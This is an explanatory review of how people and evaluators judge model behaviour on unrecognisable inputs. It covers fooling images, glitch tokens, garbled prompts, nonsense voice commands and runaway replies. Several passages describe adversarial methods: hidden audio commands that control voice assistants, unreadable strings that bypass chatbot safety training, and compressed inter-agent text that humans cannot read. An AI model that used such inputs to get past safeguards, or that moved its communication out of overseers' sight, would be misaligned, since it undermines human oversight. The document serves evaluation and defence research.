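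The first experiment used 48 of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. People saw each pattern with two labels, the one AlexNet had given it and one picked at random from the labels of the other 47. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

People can often rule out a random label easily. AlexNet labelled one orange-yellow blob a bagel, and its colour alone makes it look more like a bagel than a pinwheel. The second experiment therefore replaced the random label with the network's second choice, which for this image was "pretzel". Even then, 91% of people preferred the network's first choice more often than not.

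In the third experiment, people saw all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer, while another answered the question "What is this?" Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of the first group and 90% of the second agreed with the machine more often than chance.

The fourth experiment used images that look like static. Each participant saw eight of them side by side, with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the image that best fitted the label. This time 81% of people did better than chance. However, anyone who looks very closely can see a small object-like patch in these images, often near the centre. People improved over the eight rounds, which Zhou and Firestone took as a hint that training might help. But all eight images stayed on the screen, so anyone who had confidently matched one could rule it out for later labels, and this alone could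 explain the improvement.

Zhou and Firestone concluded that intuition is a fairly reliable guide to how machines misclassify images, but they did not claim that people recognise objects in them. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and they think the same is true of the bagel image. Neither the network nor the participants could make this distinction, because they had to pick whichever label fit best.

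### Two ways to score the same answers

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and objected to the scoring. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses at random matches the machine's label on one image on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. A person who matched the machine on only 2 images therefore counted as much as someone who matched it on all 48.

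Blindfolded participants would do quite well by this rule. Their probability of getting exactly k matches is

P(k) = [48! / (k! · (48 − k)!)] · (1/48)^k · (47/48)^(48 − k)

which gives these results:

| Matches out of 48 | Share of blindfolded guessers | Share counted as agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.2% | 18.6% |
| 2 or more | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Total | 100% | 45.0% |

So the 88% should be compared with 45%, not zero. The rule also makes weak effects look strong. If everyone had a 10% chance of matching the machine on each image, the rule would count about 98% of them as agreeing.

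Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which a person and the network agreed. The table shows their figures beside the original ones.

| Task | People counted as above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
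| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: "What is this?" with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: match a label to one of 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: which other digit did the machine see? | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with a misleading texture | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

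In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants chose the network's label for as many as half of the images. For at least three-quarters of the images, the label people chose most often differed from the network's. On average, the network's label ranked ninth or tenth among people's choices. A few images looked like the object the network named, such as one it labelled a chain-link fence. Others had a colour or a repeated shape that suited several labels.

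Dujmović and colleagues report that agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. Zhou and Firestone counted only 10 such images, so the higher figure probably includes some where agreement was above chance, but by too little to be statistically significant.

On average, people chose the same label as the network for only 10% of the images, though this is nearly five times the rate expected from guessing. An evaluator who wants to know how often people would agree with the network needs that average, because beating chance is compatible with disagreeing on most images.

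### Five further experiments

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants had used simple features to eliminate labels. To test this, they showed people ten of the images and asked them to choose between the network's label and three others that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, the network called an image with a bright orange curve a volcano, and the other labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had been over 99% confident in its answer with 1,000 labels available, including all of these. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Another group, who saw the same images with the network's label and three random ones, chose the network's label 49.8% of the time.

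Neither 28.5% nor 49.8% is a neutral measure of how well people understand the images. For the 28.5% result, the researchers chose competing labels that were tempting. The images were identical, so the 21-point difference came entirely from the wrong labels people could choose. A published agreement rate for fooling images therefore means little without the list of labels.

The second experiment varied the images instead. Nguyen and colleagues had produced five patterns for each class, and 100 people chose the ones that looked most and least like the class. When new participants saw the best patterns with random alternatives, they agreed with the network far more often than chance. They agreed less often than chance on the worst patterns, although the network was equally confident about both.

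Next, the researchers compared all four sets of fooling images from 2014, offering ten labels each time. Average agreement was about 26% for images made to fool ImageNet networks. Among images made to fool digit networks, agreement was only slightly above the 10% expected by chance for patterns, and no better than chance for static.

The fourth experiment used new static images, made by adjusting random pixels until AlexNet or ResNet-18 assigned a chosen class over 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these images alongside photographs of the class and picked the one that supposedly contained it. Their choices matched the networks' labels no more often than chance for either network, and no individual image did significantly better. The eight static images from 2019, which had faint central patches, were therefore unrepresentative of static in general.

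The last experiment used 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Any two networks agreed on more than 90% of them. Dujmović and colleagues report that when people chose among competing labels, a person and a network agreed about 10% of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that people chose the networks' label only slightly less often than the 25% expected from guessing, which would put agreement nearer 20%. Both figures are low, and people agreed with each other more than with the networks.

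Disagreement was more likely in this experiment because one of the researchers had removed images that looked like real examples of their class, and because the competing labels were based on what 20 other people had said the images looked like. With random labels, agreement was again well above chance.

The two teams also disagree about the cause. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people may miss some patterns because of the limits of human eyes and computer screens, while a network receives the exact pixel values. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produced some images that people could match to a label and others that they couldn't. They add that networks also fail when an object has an unusual colour or pose, even though anyone can see these changes. Limited eyesight is a good explanation for why people miss very faint perturbations, but a poor one for patterns with bold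 lines and colours.

### When people reject the inherited label

An attack on a recognisable photograph creates a different problem, because the altered image keeps its original label, which people may no longer accept. Bartoldson and colleagues based their estimate for CIFAR-10 on the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which an attack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4, a chatbot model from 2023, sorted the attacked images into the ten classes and rated their confidence as high or low.

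On average, the three people gave the original label for about 64% of these images. Assuming they would have been right about the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

The judges also misclassified some of the unaltered photographs, so some of their errors were ordinary mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore called an image invalid only if fewer than two of the four judges gave the original label and no person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, while the rest did not clearly show anything.

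That 39% is about 280 images on which the benchmark marks the network wrong when it gives the same answer as people. Removing all the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

These numbers are rough because three of the four judges were members of the research team, the fourth was a model, and the judges could not answer "none of these".

Subtler changes also affect people. Dujmović and colleagues describe an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), who flashed altered photographs for around 70 milliseconds. Participants were slightly more likely to call a cat a dog if the researchers had altered the picture in that direction, but their accuracy fell by less than 10%. Zhou and Firestone point out that these images were made using a model of the human retina, whereas the images in their own study were made only to fool machines. Veerabadran, Goldman and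 colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that perturbations made for networks can influence people's choices.

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, images made by attacking robust networks can fool people who look for as long as they like, whereas images made by attacking ordinary networks fool people only when viewing time is short. As networks become more robust, evaluators will therefore have more reason to check with people whether the labels inherited from the original images still apply.

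### Images that make two networks disagree

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a way to generate test images without assuming any label. The program starts with static and adjusts it until, say, network A confidently classifies it as a 3 and network B as a 7. At least one network must be wrong, whatever the right answer is. People need to judge the image only once, after the program has finished.

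The program tries to maximise this score:

c(x) = min{p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3)}

Here p_A(3) is the probability network A assigns to image x containing a 3. Each digit has its own yes-or-no output. If A assigns 95% to 3 and 2% to 7, and B assigns 90% to 7 and 5% to 3, the score is the smallest of 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95, which is 0.90.

When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the images often looked meaningless to the researchers, even if one network's training had included many pictures of things other than digits. Thirty people then judged 720 of the images, from all pairs of models, along with 100 ordinary digits. They rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, from 0% to 100%, and could give zero to all of them. The model that best predicted their ratings learns what images of each digit look like, not just how to tell digits apart. No model predicted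 a person's ratings as well as the other participants' average did.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four highly robust ImageNet networks. They avoided unrecognisable images, arguing that classifiers learn to tell objects from each other rather than from non-objects. Their program searched the outputs of an image generator instead of adjusting pixels, so every image contained something like an object. For each of 1,008 images, ten people chose between two networks' labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

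Each network agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the images made with it, while the other participants' majority answer predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The first result is less dramatic than it looks, because the four networks' figures had to average about 50%. The two networks used to make each image always gave opposite answers, so each human answer agreed with exactly one of them. No network was much closer to people than the rest, although the experiment could have revealed such a difference.

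Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more.

People could have produced the 81.3% figure without recognising the objects. If an image vaguely resembles a frog, nearly everyone will choose "tailed frog" over "container ship", even if nobody would have called it a frog without the prompt. Participants could not answer "neither", and the lowest level of confidence they could report was "guessing".

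### How the question shapes the answer

Forced guesses can look like agreement. Suppose five people have to name a digit for an image of static and each guesses at random. The probability that at least two of them pick the same digit is

1 − (10 · 9 · 8 · 7 · 6)/10^5 = 69.8%

In most cases, then, some digit would get two or more votes, and a dataset that recorded only the most popular answer would not show that everyone had guessed.

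Borji gave the five people in his pilot a "cannot tell" button. At the two strongest levels of distortion, they pressed it for about 28 of 35 images and named the right class for only 3. Without the button, they would have had to guess among ten classes for those 28 images, and about 3 of the guesses would have been right by luck. This would have roughly doubled measured accuracy without anyone recognising more images. The metamer experiments had no such option, so lucky guesses can inflate their accuracy in the same way.

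Guessing what a machine said is also a different task from naming an image. The instruction to guess the machine's answer made almost no difference to average agreement on the patterns with 48 labels, but it was decisive for the altered digits. People would call a slightly damaged 4 a 4, but Zhou and Firestone asked them which of the other nine digits the machine had labelled it as. An evaluator who used those guesses as correct labels would score the network's mistake as correct.

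Some studies ask people a third question, which is whether an image looks altered. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating attacks with human judges, each participant rates how modified 106 images look. Participants also complete six attention checks, and anyone who fails two is excluded. These ratings are a sensible way to measure whether an attack is noticeable, but they don't measure whether the image is recognisable, because people can notice that a photograph of a dog looks altered and still see the dog.

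### Agreement that an image shows nothing

None of these studies reports how often people agree that an image clearly shows none of the classes. That judgement is the most useful one for an evaluation that includes static.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, came closest. They used an image generator to make 20,000 images near the borders between digits, where a network is undecided or two networks disagree. They asked people "Is this image a digit?" and kept the answers of 276 participants, with about seven answers per image.

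They used the answers mainly to train a network that predicts the share of people who would say yes. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the real shares, so people's answers followed a pattern that a network could learn. But the correlation doesn't show how often everyone said no to the same image. Even if all seven answers for an image were no, up to 35% of people could still say yes, at 95% confidence.

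All ten attention checks were ordinary handwritten digits, so someone who answered yes every time would have passed. Participants had also practised on ten images, with feedback on whether each was a number, so they partly learned the researchers' standard rather than applying their own.

In a second experiment, 246 people had to name a digit from 0 to 9, with no other option. A filter had kept only images that more than half of people were predicted to call a digit, so the set could include images that nearly half of the participants would not have called a digit. Some of their disagreement reflected lasting differences between people. Networks that Wei and colleagues adjusted to individual participants predicted those participants' choices about 5 percentage points better than networks adjusted to the whole group. Replacing one annotator with another could therefore change the labels of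 ambiguous images, which is a concern for *OmniInput*, where three annotators scored the images.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images*, measured three people's brain activity in a scanner while they judged whether images showed animals. One of the three was a researcher on the project. In early visual areas, the relationships among responses were closer to those for the original photographs when people saw slightly perturbed versions than when they saw noise-like fooling images. This fits the researchers' description of the fooling images as meaningless noise to people, but they don't report how many people saw them that way.

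Golan and colleagues' data could answer part of the question. Participants could give zero to every digit, so their ratings should show how often all 30 people saw no digit in the same image. The published analysis combines these zeros with all the other ratings in a single correlation for each model. Borji reports how often people pressed "cannot tell", but not whether different people pressed it for the same images. *VisAlign* had far more judges per image, but its single abstention option doesn't separate people who firmly rejected every label from people who were unsure.

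A new study would have to mix static with clear and faint digits, because high agreement on a test made up almost entirely of static could come from inattentive annotators. If two people each answered "not a digit" to a random 98% of images without looking, they would agree on 96% of the images (0.98² + 0.02²).

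## Unreadable text and speech, and evidence from systems in use

A chatbot accepts any string of characters, including ones that people cannot read, and a voice assistant's microphone picks up sounds in the room. These systems write replies or take actions instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so people can sometimes judge what they did without knowing what the input meant.

### Tokens that models misread

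A language model receives text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary rather than as letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into these tokens, usually by starting with very short pieces and repeatedly joining neighbours according to a list of rules. The model then looks up an embedding for each token. Training adjusts these embeddings, but the embedding of a token that rarely occurs in the training text gets few adjustments. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives this as the cause of glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that lead a model to produce erratic or incoherent output.

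In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and classed it as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. On average, 14.88% of tokens failed. In Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, 29,451 of 248,320 tokens failed. The criterion is strict, because even an ordinary word counts as a glitch token if the model miscounts its letters. Far fewer tokens probably cause really odd behaviour.

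These tasks have correct answers even if the string means nothing, so anyone can check whether a model has repeated "rastructure" correctly. A digit classifier shown static has no correct answer to give, because it can only name a digit.

Many glitch tokens are also easy for people to read. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model correctly described an icon library when the prompt contained "fort awesome", but described a fort-building game when the prompt contained "fortawesome". Strings like this appear in product names, database fields and code, so they can reach working systems in ordinary use, which random static rarely does.

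The problem often lies in how the tokeniser splits the text. When Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens with sequences of other tokens that spell the same text, the average failure rate fell from 14.88% to 2.27%, and no normal token stopped working. A cruder repair, deleting the joining rules that produce glitch tokens, fixed 40.73% of them in Qwen3.8-27B but raised the overall failure rate from 11.86% to 12.74%. This happened because the tokeniser also uses those rules to build ordinary words, such as "Infrastructure" from "rastructure".

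Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. For these two models they cite other people's reports, including one from OpenAI's developer forum, rather than their own tests.

### Scrambled prompts that work like ordinary ones

Glitch tokens make a model misread text that people understand, but unreadable text can also work on a model like an ordinary instruction. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) collected 100 replies to each of 100 ordinary instructions from Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. For each instruction, a program then searched for a string of tokens that made those replies as probable as possible. For "Describe the star formation process", it found a string that starts with "Produ bundcules" and ends with "cation of stars efect".

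They measured how well such a string p imitates the original prompt p* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

d = average of [log P(reply | p*) − log P(reply | p)]

The average is over the model's replies to the original prompt, and d is 0 if each reply is as likely after one prompt as after the other. The garbled string for star formation scored 4.4. Melamed and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the same replies, and its suggestion, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical reply is about 80 times less probable after the garbled string than after the original, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. These factors are large because small differences in the probability of each token multiply over a whole reply. In a 100-token reply, a factor of 12 million means each token is on average about 15% less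 probable.

The garbled prompts were closer to the originals than GPT-4's guesses were in 92% of cases when the search started from GPT-4's guess, but in only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. The best ones therefore began as readable English, and some still contain phrases, such as "aerate soil", that a person could use to guess the topic.

Many of the strings also worked on other models. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 3 for how well it answered the original instruction. Gemini Pro's replies got the top rating for 75 of the 100 strings, GPT-4's own for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B itself. All these models are now at least two years old.

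In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use the information in such text. They searched for scrambled versions of short passages that two models could translate back into English, then asked other models questions about the passages in plain English. Some passages stated invented facts, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. Others were simple arithmetic problems. The table gives average accuracy for the five models that weren't used in the search.

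| Version of the passage | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 98% | 88% |
| Words shuffled, with stray symbols added | 54% | 27% |
| Scrambled by the search | 80% | 54% |

The shuffled passages measure how well a model can do with keywords alone. In the published example about a share price, the scrambled version still contains "stock", "Inc." and "20%". But the models did much better on the scrambled passages than on the shuffled ones, so the search had preserved more than keywords.

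Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 scrambled instructions paired with readable answers. In a standard comparison of chatbots, these models did about as well as models trained on the readable instructions, winning 49.7% of the time on average. This is weak evidence that models learn from the scrambled text, because they may have learned mostly from the answers. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B scored 57.9% after training on scrambled instructions, 56.9% with random tokens in their place, and 60.4% with no instructions at all. The scrambled instructions had a clearer advantage with the larger Llama-3-70B, which scored 69.3% with them, 66.8% with random tokens, and 55.9% with no instructions.

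### How opaque the scrambled prompts are

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied 208 unreadable prompts, each ten tokens long. Each made the open model Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a natural English prompt did. The researchers could shorten 73% of the unreadable prompts without changing the output, but the last token was almost always essential, and it often led naturally into the first word of the continuation. They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. For half of the tokens, at most 15 of these replacements left the output unchanged.

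Melamed and colleagues had found that replacing a token with a marker for "unknown" usually disturbed a garbled prompt more than an ordinary one. The two results are compatible, because if only 15 replacements in 10,000 are harmless, an arbitrary one will nearly always have an effect.

People could partly tell which tokens mattered. The four researchers marked the tokens that seemed important, and these had a median of 2 harmless replacements, compared with 15 for the rest. But the researchers knew what the model had written in response, which an annotator who sees only the prompt would not know.

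Some effects of gibberish don't depend on a hidden meaning. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) put mostly meaningless text in front of difficult science questions. Qwen3.5-27B answered 55.2% of them correctly, compared with 54.4% after readable but irrelevant instructions and 41.1% with the best of seven standard prompts. The gibberish kept a few English words that set the format of the answer, and these may account for much of the gain. The scores are also consistent with a test of only 90 questions, and on the smallest of the four models, gibberish did worse than the best standard prompt. In these tests, gibberish was also a poor way to convey a specific instruction. When the aim was to make Qwen3.5-27B always choose option A, gibberish succeeded 56.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for readable text.

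Unreadable strings can also bypass some chatbots' safety training, so developers have a reason to test chatbots on such strings even if ordinary users never type them.

### Text that models write for each other

Unreadable text may become common in working systems because developers want it there. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents for another model, without regard for human readers. The compressed texts mix several languages with abbreviations, emoji and logical symbols. Such text could save space in an AI agent's memory or in messages between agents.

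University students and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered three multiple-choice questions on each of ten long passages. The students answered less accurately from the compressed text than from the original, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. In a larger test with 214 questions, Gemini got 97.2% right from the original passages, 93.5% from versions compressed by GPT-5.4, and 77.1% from versions compressed by the Chinese model Kimi. So models can usually read each other's shorthand, but how much accuracy they lose depends on which model wrote it.

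Whether this text counts as unreadable depends on the reader. The published example, a compressed court judgment, consists largely of English abbreviations and Chinese legal phrases. A lawyer who knows both languages could probably follow much of it, whereas no one could make sense of a random string.

Evaluators can still mark the answers, because they have the original document. They lose that advantage if a system keeps only the compressed version, or if agents write messages to each other that never existed in readable form.

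### Speech that a recogniser obeys

Unintelligible sound is more useful to an attacker than static, because someone who wants to control a phone while its owner is in the room has a reason to use a command the owner won't understand.

*Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) describes a listening test with twelve nonsense recordings that Google's voice assistant had obeyed. Twenty people took part, and 17 gave valid results. All 17 correctly transcribed two ordinary sentences included to check their attention. Three recognised the command "turn on light", but nobody identified any other command or the wake-up phrase "Hey Google". Eight heard no meaning in any of the nonsense recordings. Others wrote down unrelated words, such as "hands off the yacht".

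*Can you hear me now?* (2020) objects that accurate transcription is an extremely high bar for comprehension of such recordings. Listeners who can't write down a command might still notice that it is speech, or pick the right command from two options. Similarly, naming a fooling image is a different task from choosing among labels for it, and the labels offered greatly affected people's results. Transcription tests also don't measure whether someone near a voice assistant would notice a command in time to stop it, which is what matters for these devices.

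In other experiments, commands were hidden in a carrier recording that people could understand. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) describes commands that a recogniser picked up from recordings in which people heard something else. After a test with 22 listeners, the researchers concluded that people could not understand the hidden commands. None of the listeners was a native English speaker, and they got about one word in eight wrong even in the unaltered recordings. When the carrier is speech, these recordings are more like perturbed photographs than like static, because people can label them correctly with the words they hear.

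A later test suggests that the early commands no longer work so well. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) recreated two older kinds of unintelligible command. None of the five speech-recognition models or products tested with the first kind accurately recognised the distorted wake-up phrases, and no model tested with the second kind recognised it. Recordings of the first kind were also more intelligible than their reputation suggests, scoring above 0.5 on average on a computed measure of intelligibility that usually runs from 0 to 1. The survey attributes the failures partly to makers of voice assistants reducing sensitivity to noisy sound to avoid accidental activation. However, a test of old recordings can't rule out that someone could make new ones that work.

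### Judging the reply instead of the input

If an AI agent receives a corrupted file and responds by deleting a customer's records, annotators can tell from the action that something went wrong, without deciphering the file. Sometimes a program can judge the action instead.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, offer a worked case. Their program draws random numbers and converts them into strings of 40 tokens from a small helper model's vocabulary. The resulting prompts are mixtures of characters from different scripts, with no clear request. Instead of asking what a prompt means, they check whether the reply wastes computing power, either by running to at least 20,000 tokens or by repeating itself. For repetition they use the score

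r = 1 − D_2 · D_3 · D_4

where D_n is the share of distinct sequences among all runs of n consecutive items in the reply. If nothing repeats, every D_n is 1 and r is 0. A reply counts as severely repetitive if r is at least 0.99, which happens, for example, if only about a fifth of the sequences of each length are distinct.

Very long replies are rare for some models, so sampling at random would take many attempts to find them. Eshra and colleagues therefore work in stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the tenth of prompts with the longest replies got at least 878 tokens. The program generated variations of those prompts, and the top tenth of these got at least 1,719. After another round, the threshold was 8,118, and about 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000. The estimated probability is

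0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%

or about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply on average.

| Model | Share of prompts with a reply of at least 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning effort | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.03% |

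Claude's figure is low partly because a safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts. If none of the blocked prompts led to long replies, the rate among the rest was about 0.12%.

Many of the long replies contain the right response. Qwen3.5-9B wrote that the text was unreadable, drafted a polite request for clarification and labelled it final, then repeated these steps until it reached the length limit. In another case, a model produced over 14,000 tokens of mostly repetitive reasoning before a short, sensible answer, so an annotator who saw only the answer would have found nothing wrong. For GPT-5.4, the hidden reasoning usually used up the whole allowance, and the user would have received no text.

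### When a harmless reply is the wrong one

Excessive length and repetition are easy to measure because they are undesirable whatever the prompt meant. The same is true of some actions, such as leaking a password. But people who can't read the request can't tell whether a short, polite and harmless reply is correct.

Suppose a model receives the garbled string for star formation and explains how stars form. That reply is excellent by GPT-4's ratings in the experiment by Melamed and colleagues, but GPT-4 was comparing it with the readable original. Someone who saw only the garbled string would probably expect the model to ask what it meant. The correct reply depends on who sent the string and why. Asking for clarification would be a failure if another AI agent had sent the string as a compressed report, but it would be the best reply if the string came from accidental key presses.

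The same problem affects tests with encoded text. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), models often said they had decoded a message but then answered a different, harmless question, in one case with a recipe for tomato sauce. The evaluators could label these replies as failures of comprehension only because they knew the original messages.

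An unrelated reply can still do harm. If the garbled message came from a patient's heart monitor, such a reply could delay help. Judging outputs therefore works best for harms that are visible in the reply or action itself, and poorly for harms that result from ignoring something important in the input. A chatbot that answered every message with "Please rephrase" would pass any test that checked only for harmful replies, just as a classifier that always abstains never makes a confident mistake.

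### Laboratory tests and harm in use

The results on unreadable prompts and nonsense commands come from tests that researchers set up. Some used commercial products, including Google Assistant, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the weaknesses are not confined to small research models. The tests show that a product can fail on meaningless input, but not that such a failure has hurt anyone. The "fortawesome" example is closest to everyday use, since a web developer could easily type it, but a single wrong description doesn't show how many users such tokens affect, or how seriously.

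Laboratory rates don't predict rates in real use either. When Eshra and colleagues replaced one helper model with another, the share of very long replies from Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B fell from 54.5% to 0.93%, because the new prompts were a different kind of gibberish. They say their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

Developers can make tests more realistic by using conversations that resemble those of actual users. Eshra and colleagues describe one such method from OpenAI, called deployment simulation, and point out that it is imprecise for rare events, as random testing generally is.

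Incident records could be more informative than further tests, but only if they preserve the model's input. Suppose a delivery robot hits a post after its camera cable works loose. If the report records only that the robot failed to detect the post, investigators can't tell whether the model misread static or a clear picture. With the saved frames, they could tell which it was, and could run the model again to check whether it was confident, or whether it abstained and another part of the machine ignored the warning.

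An operator can estimate before any incident how many tokens runaway replies are likely to waste. If a company's chatbot received 10,000 garbled messages a day and 1.3% of them led to replies of 20,000 tokens, those replies would waste about 2.6 million tokens a day. Limiting each reply to 2,000 tokens would cut that by 90% without anyone reading the messages, but it would also cut short any longer legitimate answer.
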